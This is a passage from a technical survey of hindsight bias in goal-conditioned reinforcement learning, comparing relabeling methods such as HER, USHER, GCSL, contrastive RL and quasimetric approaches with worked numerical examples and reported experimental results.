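Blier and Ollivier tested this on a four-dimensional torus, where an agent that leaves through one side comes back in on the other. Each action moved the agent a fixed distance along one axis, and the environment added Gaussian noise. Relabeled goals from *future* made up 80% of the training goals, equivalent to k = 4. With a* available, HER learned to choose it and failed the task, averaged over five runs. Q-learning without relabeling succeeded, as did a new method that draws goals independently of the outcome.

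The tests without a* show that randomness alone doesn't necessarily make HER fail. Every move on the torus was noisy, yet HER learned there and was the most efficient method. In six dimensions, Q-learning without relabeling could no longer learn at all. HER probably worked because the agent can correct a small error on its next move, so the noise hardly changes which goals it later reaches and the ratio stays close to 1. Hindsight bias is most dangerous when chance events have lasting effects, such as when the agent falls into a trap, breaks an object or misses a deadline.

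### What determinism guarantees

Blier and Ollivier also prove that HER is unbiased in a deterministic environment where every state is reachable from every other. The expected update is then the correct Q-learning step, and with finitely many states, HER can converge only to the true optimal values. The bias arises because the goal depends on the successor even after s and a are fixed. If s and a determine the successor, knowing the goal adds no information about the successor, so the ratio is 1.

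The proof of this guarantee, in their appendix, measures the critic's error as a sum over all combinations of state, action and goal, weighted by how often each appears in training. The argument works only if every weight is positive. To ensure this, they assume that every state is reachable from every other, the exploration policy gives every action some probability, and the commanded goals cover the whole goal space. Because HER keeps a share of the commanded goals, every combination then has some chance of appearing.

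The theorem therefore excludes state-goal pairs that are never sampled. These pairs have zero weight, so their errors add nothing to the loss, however large they are. Their wrong values can also spread, because the Bellman target takes the maximum over all actions at the next state, including actions that never appear in the data for that goal. An offline dataset can easily break the coverage assumption. In the earlier example with two recorded trajectories, *future* left 15 of the 24 pairs untrained, and it would have done so even in a deterministic world.

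Reachability is needed only to guarantee coverage. In a deterministic environment with one-way doors, the ratio is still 1 for every combination that appears in training, so those combinations have no hindsight bias.

Outcomes can also appear random because the agent can't observe everything that affects them. If a door is sometimes locked and the state doesn't include the lock, the critic can't predict whether a push will open it. A motor that adds error after the algorithm has recorded the action has the same effect. The learning problem can therefore be stochastic even when the simulator is deterministic.

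### Imitating relabeled successes

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL, imitates the relabeled data without a critic. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that the ideal solution to this training problem is

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · Q(s, a, g)

where β(a | s) is the frequency of action a in the data and Q(s, a, g) is the value of that action if the agent then continues to behave as in the data. Under *final*, Q is simply the success rate.

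Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recorded attempts at the fork were gambles, of which 225 succeeded, and the other 100 took the safe route and all succeeded. The training set for g then contains 325 demonstrations, of which 69% are gambles, so an agent that imitates them will gamble 69% of the time. If the relabeling rule gives more weight to nearby goals, discounted values replace the success rates, and the gambles' share rises to 79% because the shortcut is faster.

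This calculation uses the gamble's true success rate of 25%, so GCSL doesn't overestimate it as the critic does. But GCSL copies actions in proportion to their past successes when it should choose the best one, so it can choose a poor action most often just because the data contain so many examples of it. In HER, by contrast, more gambles in the data would make the critic's estimate more precise but leave it just as biased.

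*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies this weakness in a wider family of methods, which predict the action that preceded a given outcome. The best known is Decision Transformer, which conditions on the total reward, or return, that the user wants. In the paper's gambling example, one action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The data contain all three actions equally often. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble with an average payoff of −2.5. A policy that imitates those episodes earns −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

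Paster and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves an outcome if and only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the transition probabilities unchanged, so that the ratio above is 1. Final states and total rewards often fail this condition in stochastic environments. They argue that standard offline benchmarks had not exposed the problem because most of them are deterministic or nearly so.

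Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that membership in a group reveals nothing about the environment's luck, and then conditions on the average return of the group. They compared it with Decision Transformer and with CQL, an offline method that learns a critic, over three runs. The best possible score on each task is 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
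| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The critic solved the gambling task but did worse than imitation on Connect Four, so a critic does not guarantee better results. Although these agents pursued returns rather than goal states, the same condition applies to both.

### When repeated imitation improves the policy

Russo (2026) gives a more favorable result for imitation with a single success criterion, proving in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of one policy's successes never lowers the success rate. At the fork, one round raises it from 32.5% to 48%, although always taking the safe route would give 100%. The relative gain is at least as large as action-influence, Russo's measure of how much the success rate varies between the actions in the data. When it hardly varies, imitation hardly changes the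 policy. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

This is compatible with Paster and colleagues' example because the two results measure different things. In the gambling task, imitation raises the chance of a payoff of exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, but the average payoff is negative because a failed gamble loses so much. Russo also distinguishes the states that appear in successful episodes from the states that the new policy will visit. The successful episodes include lucky draws from the environment, which the new policy cannot reproduce by copying the actions.

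If the agent collects new data after each round and imitates its successes again, it keeps improving. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the initial data, even in stochastic environments. At the fork, each round divides the odds of gambling by four, so the share of gambles falls from 90% to 69%, 36%, 12% and then 3%. In Russo's example, where the two actions are nearly equal, closing 90% of the gap would take about 150 rounds.

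Both proofs concern one fixed objective, but relabeling mixes data from many commanded goals. Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of GCSL into two steps. The first averages the agent's behavior over all the goals it was pursuing in a given state, and the second favors the actions that worked for the relabeled goal. The second step improves on the average, but the average can be much worse than the agent's existing behavior for a particular goal. In their example, with one state and two tasks, a round of imitation reduces performance by 13%.

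The same effect can occur at the fork. Suppose half of the episodes command g and half command the trap, and the starting policy is already ideal. It always takes the safe route when the goal is g and always gambles when the goal is the trap. In the pooled data, half of the attempts are gambles, and a quarter of those reach g by accident. The relabeled data for g therefore contain one gamble for every four safe trips. After one round of imitation, the agent gambles 20% of the time when the goal is g, and its success rate for g falls from 100% to 85%. Further rounds lower it to about 80%, then 77%, and eventually toward 75%. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such steady decline is possible in general. They expect averaging to do the most harm when different goals call for different actions in the same states, and little or none when the goals take the agent through separate states.

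*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyzes GCSL and related methods whose commands include both a goal and a number of steps. In deterministic environments, these methods converge to optimal behavior, because an action that once led to g in exactly six steps can do so again. The paper also proves near-optimal behavior in environments close enough to deterministic ones, although some of the long-run results require extra conditions, such as a unique optimal policy. Further from determinism, performance can be discontinuous, so that a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes the success rate jump. The analysis assumes finite environments and exact learning, so it leaves out errors from neural networks and small samples. It helps explain why GCSL has done well on simulated robots, but it doesn't imply that GCSL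 would do well at the fork.

A critic can still be useful in nearly deterministic tasks. Zhang and Stadie found that Q-learning outperformed imitation on relabeled data, and that adding an imitation loss to Q-learning made it worse. Imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that the critic estimated would bring the agent closer to the goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* keeps imitation but adds a second loss, based on a learned measure of how close each episode's final state came to its commanded goal. At the fork, this loss would penalize gambling for g in the 75% of attempts that end in the trap.

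### Testing a trained agent for the bias

A biased critic predicts more reward than the agent goes on to collect. Schramm and colleagues measure this as the difference between the average discounted return and the critic's value at the starting state. With the sign reversed, so that a positive number means overestimation, the test works as follows:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic, and turn off exploration noise.
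2. Choose a starting state and a goal g, and record the critic's value for the action that the policy takes there.
3. Run many episodes from that state toward g and compute the discounted return of each, with the same reward and discount factor as in training.
4. Subtract the average return from the predicted value, and repeat for other goals.

For the gamble at k = 4, the prediction is 0.563 and the average return is about 0.225, a difference of 0.338. With 25 episodes, the standard error of the average return is about 0.08, so even a short test would reveal the difference.

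The comparison has to be made separately for each goal. If one goal in ten depends on such a gamble and the values for the other nine are right, the average gap is only 0.034, which is easy to mistake for noise. An overestimate for one goal can also cancel an underestimate for another in the average.

The test can also miss an overvalued action that the policy does not take. At k = 3, the critic values the gamble at 0.514, more than twice its true value, but the agent still takes the safe route. Prediction and return agree, so the error stays hidden until someone raises k or the safe route becomes slightly longer. Forcing a different first action in some test episodes and comparing the results with the critic's value for that action would expose the error.

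When the reward is −1 per step, time limits can hide part of the overestimation by making the realized return look better than it should. At γ = 0.98, an agent that can never reach its goal has a true value of −50, but its return over a 50-step episode is about −32. Longer test episodes solve this, as does adding the missing −1 rewards for an agent that is clearly trapped.

A positive gap may have causes other than relabeling. Q-learning tends to overestimate because taking the maximum over noisy estimates favors the ones that are too high, and values for untrained pairs can be wrong in either direction. A more direct check is possible where states are discrete or a simulator can return to the same state repeatedly. It compares how often each successor appears in training samples with a given state, action and goal to how often it appears when the action is repeated many times from that state.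 For the gamble, g follows in 62.5% of the training samples but only 25% of the fresh trials. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.5, the ratio from Bayes' rule.

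## Correcting the bias by reweighting relabeled data

An importance weight is a factor applied to a training sample to correct for drawing it too often or too rarely. At the fork, a quarter of the gambles reach the goal g, but 62.5% of the training samples for g are successes. Counting each success 0.4 times and each failure twice would restore the true odds. To compute such weights, an algorithm has to estimate how much the outcome influenced the choice of goal, which the early corrections to HER did not do.

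### Larger rewards for relabeled goals

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) changes the rewards instead of the weights. It multiplies the reward by λ_r on samples with commanded goals and by λ_h on samples with relabeled goals, and the designer chooses these multipliers so that relabeled samples get the higher reward. This means λ_h has to be larger than λ_r if the reward is 0 or 1, but smaller if the reward is −1 or 0, so that each step toward a relabeled goal gets a smaller penalty.

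Lanka and Wu justify this by arguing that the stored action came from a policy pursuing the commanded goal, and that the same policy might have acted differently if given the relabeled goal. In their view, HER therefore overestimates how likely the recorded behavior is, and a larger reward pushes the policy toward that behavior. But one-step Q-learning is off-policy, so the recorded action doesn't have to be likely. The argument also leaves out random successors, which cause hindsight bias.

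At the fork, the rescaling would not change the agent's choice. Suppose λ_r = 1, λ_h = 2 and k = 4, and g is the commanded goal in every attempt. Each success, by either route, then has one copy with a reward of 1 and four with a reward of 2, for an average of 1.8. The rewards for both routes increase by the same factor, so the gamble still looks better than the safe route.

Lanka and Wu tested ARCHER on two simulated tasks. In one, a two-jointed arm places its tip on a target, and in the other it flicks a spinner into position. Averaged over five runs, ARCHER learned faster than HER with several types of reward and with both the *final* and *future* rules, though HER eventually caught up in some experiments. Giving commanded goals the higher reward slowed learning. The starting positions and targets were random, but Lanka and Wu describe no randomness in what an action does. Their results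 therefore show that the rescaling can speed up learning, but not that it corrects hindsight bias.

### Removing goals that were already met

Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, object that ARCHER treats misleading and useful samples alike. Their method, Filtered HER, deletes samples in which the agent had already achieved the relabeled goal before it acted. A gripper that misses the box produces such samples, and each miss earns the full reward. They illustrate the problem by giving the bit-flipping task an extra action, which changes no bits and ends the episode but always succeeds in the relabeled data.

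The reward in these samples is correct because the goal is met. The damage probably arises because the network can generalize from them and overvalue the same action for goals that are still unmet. Manela and Biess justify deleting the samples as giving them an importance weight of zero, because an agent would never act in a state where it had already reached its goal. This holds if success ends the episode, but if the agent has to keep an object at the target, such samples occur in real episodes and deleting them removes some useful data.

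On three simulated ball-throwing tasks, with 15 runs for each method, ordinary HER had a success rate near zero, and the filter improved it on every task. The filter also greatly reduced the number of relabeled goals on the floor, where the ball stays if the agent never picks it up. In most comparisons, critics trained without the filter predicted higher values at the start of an episode even though their policies performed worse, which is the expected sign of overestimation.

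The filter does not correct the bias from the gamble. The agent has not reached g before it gambles, so the filter keeps all the lucky samples and the estimated success rate stays at 62.5%.

### The dispute over bias-corrected HER

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Addressing Hindsight Bias in Multigoal Reinforcement Learning* that relabeling changes the likelihood of the transitions used in training, which biases what the agent learns. Their algorithm, bias-corrected HER (BHER), is meant to undo this change, and they report that it outperforms several other methods on robotics tasks.

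Schramm and colleagues think that the derivation is wrong. According to them, it assumes that

p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a)

The equation means that knowing the training goal doesn't help predict the successor. This holds for a commanded goal but not for a relabeled one, because the relabeled goal depends on the successor. At the fork, the probability of a successful gamble is 0.625 given the relabeled goal (the left side) and 0.25 without it (the right side).

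If the assumption held, the transition probabilities would cancel when we compare a trajectory's likelihood under two goals, leaving only the policy's action probabilities. A weight built from action probabilities alone is the same for a lucky and an unlucky outcome of the same action, so it can't correct the bias that luck introduces. If Schramm and colleagues describe the derivation correctly, BHER is biased in stochastic environments. It may still work well on robots, since the assumption is nearly true wherever the same action almost always has the same effect.

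### Two goals for one critic

USHER, short for Unbiased Sampling for Hindsight Experience Replay, estimates the effect of the successor directly. To do this, Schramm and colleagues give the critic two goals. The policy goal g_π determines how the agent behaves, and the reward goal g_r determines what counts as success. The critic's Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, g_r, g_π) = average over s′ of [R(s′, g_r) + γ · Q(s′, π(s′, g_π), g_r, g_π)]

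where R is the reward and π(s′, g_π) is the action that the policy takes in s′ when pursuing g_π. For example, the critic could estimate how soon a robot will pass through the kitchen while it is trying to reach the garden. Ordinary HER replaces the goal in both roles. USHER keeps the commanded goal as the policy goal and relabels only the reward goal. The policy itself trains on values for which the two goals are the same.

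Separating the goals makes it possible to calculate the bias. The states an agent visits depend on the goal it is pursuing, so the chance that relabeling picks a given goal is well defined only once the policy goal is fixed. This chance also depends on T, the number of steps left in the episode, because the *future* strategy samples from the remaining states. Schramm and colleagues write it as f(g_r | s, a, g_π, T). The examples below need only the shorter forms f(g | s, a) and f(g | s′).

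### Why the inverse ratio is not enough

Relabeling multiplies the probability of a successor s′ by f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a), so the obvious weight is the inverse, f(g | s, a) / f(g | s′). In the example with k = 4, where g was the commanded goal in every gamble, the weight is 0.4/1 = 0.4 for a success and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for a failure.

These weights work only because the failed gambles also appear in the data for g, through the copies labeled with the commanded goal. If the agent had instead been pursuing other goals whenever it gambled, no failed gamble would have g as its training goal. Then f(g | s′) would be zero after the trap, so the weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no failed sample to apply it to.

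USHER avoids this by adding reward goals drawn uniformly from the goal space, without regard to what happened. If a share α of the samples for g have such independent goals and the rest have relabeled ones, the correct weight is

W = f(g | s, a) / (α · f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · f(g | s′))

The first term in the denominator is positive whenever relabeling can produce g after the action, even if f(g | s′) is zero. W can therefore never exceed 1/α.

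Take α = 0.1 and gambles that succeed 25% of the time, none of which had g as the commanded goal. Under *final*, f(g | s, a) is 0.25, and f(g | s′) is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. The relabeled samples for g are all successes, while the independent ones have the true mixture of outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of samples for g | Weight W | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached g | 92.5% | 0.27 | 25% |
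| Trapped | 7.5% | 10 | 75% |

The critic now values the gamble at 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.225, its true value, and the agent takes the safe route. Without the weights, it would have valued the gamble at 0.925 · 0.9 ≈ 0.83.

The example also shows that a small α makes the estimate noisy. With α = 0.01, failures make up only 0.75% of the samples, and each has a weight of 100. Three-quarters of the estimate then depends on these few samples, so it varies a lot from batch to batch.

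The formula is exact for a goal only if independent draws make up a fraction α of that goal's samples. The practical algorithm doesn't ensure this. It pairs each transition with one goal chosen by HER and one drawn uniformly, and multiplies their losses by 1 − α and α respectively. In a large goal space, a goal that often follows the action comes up much more often through relabeling than through uniform draws. Independent draws then make up less than α of its samples, so W corrects too little.

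### Learning how often each goal comes up

The values of f are known at the fork, but a robot has to learn them. USHER trains a second function, f_θ, to estimate them from the same transitions. With T steps left, *future* picks each of the next T states with equal probability. The goal is therefore the one achieved in the very next state with probability 1/T, and otherwise it comes from the T − 1 states after that:

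f(g | s, a, g_π, T) = average over s′ of [(1/T) · δ(g − φ(s′)) + (1 − 1/T) · f(g | s′, π(s′, g_π), g_π, T − 1)]

The symbol δ is a spike of probability at the goal that s′ achieves. Like the Bellman equation, this equation relates an estimate for the current state to an estimate for the next one, so the network can learn the estimates with the same kind of update. The estimates don't have to add up to 1, because a constant factor cancels in W.

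Blier and Ollivier had trained a similar density, but Schramm and colleagues found it unstable. Its update raised the estimate at goals the agent had just achieved but lowered it at goals chosen at the start of the episode. The estimates kept growing until one of these initially chosen goals fell nearby, and then they collapsed. USHER trains f_θ partly on relabeled goals, so that the estimate is raised and lowered in the same region of the goal space. This introduces hindsight bias into f_θ as well, which USHER corrects with a weight of the same form, using α = 0.5.

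### What clipping lets back in

Large weights make training noisy, so USHER clips the critic's weights to the range from 1/(1 + c) to 1 + c. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance with c at about 0.3, which allows weights between 0.77 and 1.3. They report that the bias from clipping is negligible in most of their environments when c is above 1.

How much bias returns depends on how large the weights need to be. The table applies the limits to the two versions of the gamble, using the plain inverse ratio for the one in which g was always the commanded goal:

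| Estimated success rate (true rate 25%) | No weights | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g was always the commanded goal, k = 4 | 62.5% | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| g was never the commanded goal, α = 0.1 | 92.5% | 88% | 76% | 25% |

The agent prefers the gamble if the estimate is above 59%. In the first case, even tight clipping changes its choice, although the value is still twice what it should be. In the second case, the agent keeps gambling at either setting, because the few failures in the data need a weight of 10 and get at most 2. A designer who knows of a risky action should therefore check how often its failures appear in the training data for the goal before choosing c.

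### The experiments

Schramm and colleagues first tested the methods on a small grid, where they could calculate the correct values. A robot could take a short path across a zone with a 75% chance of disabling it, or a longer path without risk. They ran 1,000 episodes with k = 8. The values learned by USHER and by Q-learning without relabeling quickly approached the correct ones, and both agents took the long path. HER overestimated the value of the short path and took it.

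For tasks with continuous states, USHER builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Each method was trained five times. On the torus with a freeze action, HER again always froze, while USHER learned to reach the goal. In a driving task with random noise added to the car's actions, HER did well at low noise, but its overestimation grew with the noise, and this affected USHER much less. In another driving task, a traffic light was green for one second, yellow for one and red for four, starting from a random color. HER learned to run the red light, but USHER learned to wait and succeeded more often.

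In the throwing task, a simulated arm on a mobile base had to throw a ball to a random location. In half of the episodes, wind could blow the ball off course. HER and USHER learned equally fast at first, but HER then fell behind and reached a 55% success rate, compared with 75% for USHER. This is good evidence that the correction matters in a task more complex than a grid, though wind in half of the episodes is a strong source of randomness.

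The last test used a wheeled robot whose shorter path to the goal was sometimes blocked. In simulation, HER kept driving into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time. USHER hit the obstacle once and then went around it, with a success rate near 100%. On the physical robot, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4 of 10. Both always succeeded when the path was clear.

Ten trials per method are too few to show a difference. If the methods were equally good and the ten successes were split at random, USHER would lead by at least this much about a third of the time. The physical robot also replayed action sequences recorded in simulation, so it couldn't react to what happened during the trial. The simulated results are much stronger evidence for USHER than the physical ones.

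USHER matched HER on the deterministic Fetch tasks of reaching, pushing and sliding. The correct weight on these tasks is always 1, so this result suggests that estimating the weights adds little noise when no correction is needed.

### Costs and limits

USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per training batch as HER. Schramm and colleagues did not find this a problem, because most of their training time went into simulation. The extra computation would matter more for an offline learner, which runs no simulation. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate density by deriving a similar weight from the critic.

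The proof that USHER is unbiased also relies on the Markov assumption that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task violates this assumption because the wind is drawn once per episode and then stays fixed, so earlier movements can reveal information about it that the current state does not. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its own reward, and Schramm and colleagues suspect that the hidden wind is the cause. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it applies only with unlimited data, and they leave the bias with limited data as an open question.

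The main text gives the critic's α as 0.01, but the appendix lists 0.1 for all the continuous tasks. The discrepancy matters for anyone reproducing the method, because the largest possible weight before clipping is 100 with the first value and 10 with the second.

Reweighting corrects the values of goals that the agent sometimes achieves, but it can't help with a goal or a state-goal pair that has no samples, because a weight only multiplies existing data. USHER's uniform draws add unachieved goals to training if the designer can specify the goal space. But every such sample is a failure, so the critic gets no examples of reaching those goals. The weight is also undefined for them, because f(g | s, a) and f(g | s′) are both zero and W becomes 0/0.

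### A different bias in multi-step targets

Some work on reducing bias in HER concerns an error that comes from multi-step updates rather than from luck. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces *Multi-step HER*, which adds up the relabeled rewards over n recorded steps before using the critic's estimate. Rewards then spread backwards faster than with one-step updates, but the target also depends on the recorded actions after the first one, which the agent chose while pursuing another goal.

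Suppose that in a deterministic world the relabeled goal is two steps away and the first recorded action is the right one. With γ = 0.98, that action's value is 0.98. But the agent was pursuing a different goal and spent the next two steps moving away, which left it three steps from the relabeled one. A three-step target is then 0.98³ · 0.96 = 0.90, so the critic would undervalue a good action because of what the agent did afterwards. A one-step target would have been correct. Lanka and Wu blamed HER's bias on this mismatch between recorded actions and the relabeled goal, and it does cause errors in multi-step targets.

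The usual remedies are to combine targets of several lengths or to generate the later steps with a learned world model and the current policy's actions. Importance weights on the actions are another option, but in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Chen (2023) point out that these weights are noisy and, with a deterministic policy, can reduce the method to one-step learning. They also argue that some of the bias is useful because the recorded actions are sometimes better than those the current policy would take, so their algorithm learns from the upper part of the distribution of targets. It also limits the errors that build up once the agent is at the goal, and it remained effective with ten-step targets.

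Wu and Chen kept to deterministic environments to exclude hindsight bias. Their preference for high targets would be risky at the fork, where the highest targets come from gambles that happened to succeed. USHER's weight corrects for the successor of a single transition but does not account for later actions chosen for another goal. An agent that uses multi-step targets in a stochastic environment would need both corrections.

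## Training on goals chosen independently of the outcome

Picking the training goal without looking at what followed the action also avoids hindsight bias. An independent goal carries no information about the next state s′, so the ratio f(g | s′) / f(g | s, a) is 1 and the data need no weights. At the fork, an independently drawn g is paired with failed gambles three times as often as with successful ones, and the critic's estimate converges to the true 25%. Independent goals also fill gaps in coverage, because a goal from one trajectory can be paired with a state from another.

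Most independently chosen goals bring no reward. Suppose the goal space has sides of length 1, and a goal counts as reached when the state is within 0.05 of it in every coordinate. A random goal then matches a given state about once in 10,000 draws in four dimensions and once in a million in six. The *random* rule, which did worst in the 2017 robot experiments, chooses goals in almost this way. Methods that rely on independent goals therefore need another source of reward signal, usually the goals the agent did achieve.

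### Making the reward infinitely sparse

In δ-DQN, Blier and Ollivier start from a reward of 1 for coming within a distance ε of the goal. As ε shrinks, successes become rarer, so they divide the reward by the volume of the region that counts as success. The larger reward offsets the rarity, and the average effect of the reward on the update approaches a limit. In that limit, the reward raises the value of the goal that the current state achieves. The algorithm can make this update at every transition, even when the randomly chosen goal doesn't match the one achieved.

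Each update has two terms. In a table with learning rate η, they are:

q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · [γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g)]

The first term, the reward, uses the goal achieved in s, before the action, so it can't be biased toward next states reached by luck. The second term uses an independently drawn goal g and passes value back from the next state. The first term only raises values and the second lowers them again, so the two balance on average when the values are correct.

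The table holds a density, which is the ordinary value Q divided by how often training draws the goal. With N equally likely goals, the density q is N times Q. Blier and Ollivier use a density because, in a continuous space with noise, the probability of hitting any exact point is zero. For a given goal, the conversion scales every action's value by the same factor, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

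In the fork with ten equally likely goals and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent stays at g once it arrives. Every step at g adds η to the value there. One draw in ten picks g for the second term, and each such draw removes η times a tenth of the value. The two effects cancel on average when q = 100. A successful gamble has a target of 0.9 · 100 = 90 and a failed one has 0, so the gamble's value averages 22.5. The safe route is worth 0.9⁶ · 100 = 53.1, so the agent correctly prefers it.

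δ-DQN is the method that reached the goal on the torus with the freeze action, where HER failed. Without that action, it still learned in six dimensions but failed above 15, where HER still learned. With the simulated Fetch arm, δ-DQN learned to move the gripper to a target but not to push a box, a task that HER solves easily. The arm often pushed the box by chance, so Blier and Ollivier rule out poor exploration as the cause.

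Blier and Ollivier suggest two other causes. One is that the network has to accurately represent both very high densities near the goal and low ones everywhere else. The other is that the updates have high variance. The update's first term quickly teaches the critic the value of being at a goal, but only the second term can carry that value to other states. With 1,000 goals, a transition passes value back for any particular goal about once in 1,000 draws. Choosing goals more closely related to the current state would speed this up, but they see no obvious way to do that without bringing back HER's bias.

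### Random states as negative examples

Contrastive methods turn goal-reaching into a classification problem. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) trains a classifier that takes a state, an action and a candidate goal, and predicts whether the candidate came from the future that followed the action or from a random point in the data. The random states are the negative examples, and the algorithm draws them independently of the outcome.

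If C is the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to "future", then

C / (1 − C) = p₊(g | s, a) / p(g)

Here p₊(g | s, a) is the probability density of g among future states, with nearer ones weighted more heavily, and p(g) is its density among the random states. A classifier output of 0.8 means g is four times as common after this action as in the data overall. Dividing by p(g) doesn't change which action looks best for g.

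The fork example shows why this avoids the bias. The earlier dataset has 900 gambles, of which 225 succeeded, and 100 safe trips. If we use only the final states, 32.5% of all attempts end at g. After a gamble the figure is 25%, so the ratio is 0.25/0.325 = 0.77. After choosing the safe route, it is 1/0.325 = 3.08. The safe route's ratio is four times as high, which matches the difference in success rates. The failed gambles affect the result even though none of them ended at g, because each one reduces the share of gambles that lead to g.

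This simple version describes only the policy that collected the data. To evaluate a new policy, C-learning trains on single transitions and uses each one in three ways:

- The next state s′ is a positive example with weight 1 − γ.
- A random state g is a negative example with weight 1.
- The same g is also a positive example with weight γw, where w is the classifier's current ratio C / (1 − C) for reaching g from s′.

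The last item functions as a Bellman update. If g is easy to reach from s′, the weight w is large, and the classifier learns that g often follows from s as well. The algorithm calculates w using the action the current policy would take at s′ if its goal were g.

Eysenbach and colleagues also used this derivation to predict the best share of random states among the goals for ordinary Q-learning when the remaining goals are next states. The predicted share is (1 + γ)/2, or 99.5% at γ = 0.99. In their experiment on a small continuous grid, Q-learning was very sensitive to this share, and the best value almost exactly matched the prediction. The formula doesn't apply directly to the *future* strategy, which also draws goals from many steps ahead.

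### Whose chance of success the classifier estimates

Contrastive RL is a simpler method that drops the update through the next state. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take positive examples from later in the same trajectory and negative examples from other trajectories in the batch. The critic is the inner product of two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The exponential of the optimal critic equals the probability of reaching the goal divided by p(g).

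C-learning estimates how likely the policy is to reach g when it is pursuing g, while contrastive RL estimates how likely the agent was to reach g on average over the goals it was pursuing when it collected the data. Suppose an action leads to a junction next to g, but the agent turned toward g there in only 10% of the recorded episodes because it had other goals in the rest. C-learning gives the action nearly full credit if the current policy would turn toward g, while contrastive RL gives it about a tenth of full credit.

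This also limits what an agent can learn from negatives about pairs that no trajectory connects. In the earlier stitching example, one recording goes from E to C and another from C to D. D never follows E within a recording, so contrastive RL trains on the pair only as a negative example, which treats D as hard to reach from E even though a route exists through C.

The 2022 paper proves that one round of contrastive RL approximately improves the policy. The proof assumes that training discards relabeled examples whose recorded actions would have had a very different probability if the agent had been pursuing the achieved goal. This filter could hurt performance in practice, so the main experiments leave it out.

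Contrastive RL still performed well. It was the only method tested that solved a task in which a simulated arm moves an object from one bin to another. On a standard set of offline mazes for a four-legged robot, it beat all the baselines on five of six datasets. In online training, a combination of contrastive RL and C-learning was consistently among the best of the contrastive methods.

### Temporal distances in random environments

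A temporal distance d(s, g) measures how long it takes to get from s to g, and it is small when the value is high. The shortest route from s to g can't be longer than a route through some other state w, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). Some networks satisfy this triangle inequality by construction, which lets them combine parts of different trajectories without a separate update for each step. Earlier methods of this type, such as QRL, assumed that the environment was deterministic.

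Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, remove this assumption. Their method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), starts from a contrastive estimate and adds a one-step condition:

e^(−d((s, a), g)) = average over s′ of γ · e^(−d(s′, g))

The exponentials turn distances back into values, up to a factor that depends only on the goal. Averaging distances would fail at the fork because the trap is infinitely far from g, which would make the gamble's average distance infinite even though its average value is 0.225. TMD applies the condition to each transition with every goal in the batch, all but one of which come from other samples.

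A second condition sets the distance from a state to each of its own actions to zero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the state to g can't exceed the distance to g after any action, including the best one. TMD can therefore learn about the best behavior without taking a maximum over actions. Myers and colleagues prove that the idealized algorithm converges to the optimal distances if the data cover all states and actions.

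TMD's results in random environments were mixed. OGBench includes mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. In one of these, with a four-legged robot and exploratory data, TMD succeeded in 49.6% of trials, compared with 32.0% for the next best method. In another, with a point-shaped agent and short trajectories, TMD succeeded in 29.3%, more than QRL (8.6%) and contrastive RL (4.1%) but less than simple behavioral cloning (31.5%). GCIVL, which learns values for states rather than for actions, reached 44.4%.

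Learning from one-step conditions can also be too slow for long routes. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) keeps the built-in triangle inequality but takes targets from waypoints several steps ahead on the recorded trajectory. In a test with a simulated humanoid in a giant maze and short training trajectories, a mixture of nearby and distant waypoints gave a success rate of 26.5%, compared with 0% when the waypoint was always the next state.

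The drawback of longer targets is that they depend on the actions in the recording. Assuming a finite table and full coverage, the method is guaranteed only to produce a policy at least as good as the one that collected the data. It can still join short recordings. On a physical robot arm, Zheng and colleagues trained it on recordings of single tasks, then tested whether it could move up to four objects in sequence with one photograph as the goal. Only this method and one other ever completed the two hardest tasks.

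### Grounded Transitive RL

Grounded Transitive RL, or GTRL, combines independent goals with a faster way of spreading value over long distances. Chowdhury and colleagues built it in 2026 on an earlier method called Transitive RL, which estimates a long route by multiplying the values of two shorter ones:

Q(s, a, g) ← max over w of Q(s, a, w) · Q(w, a_w, g)

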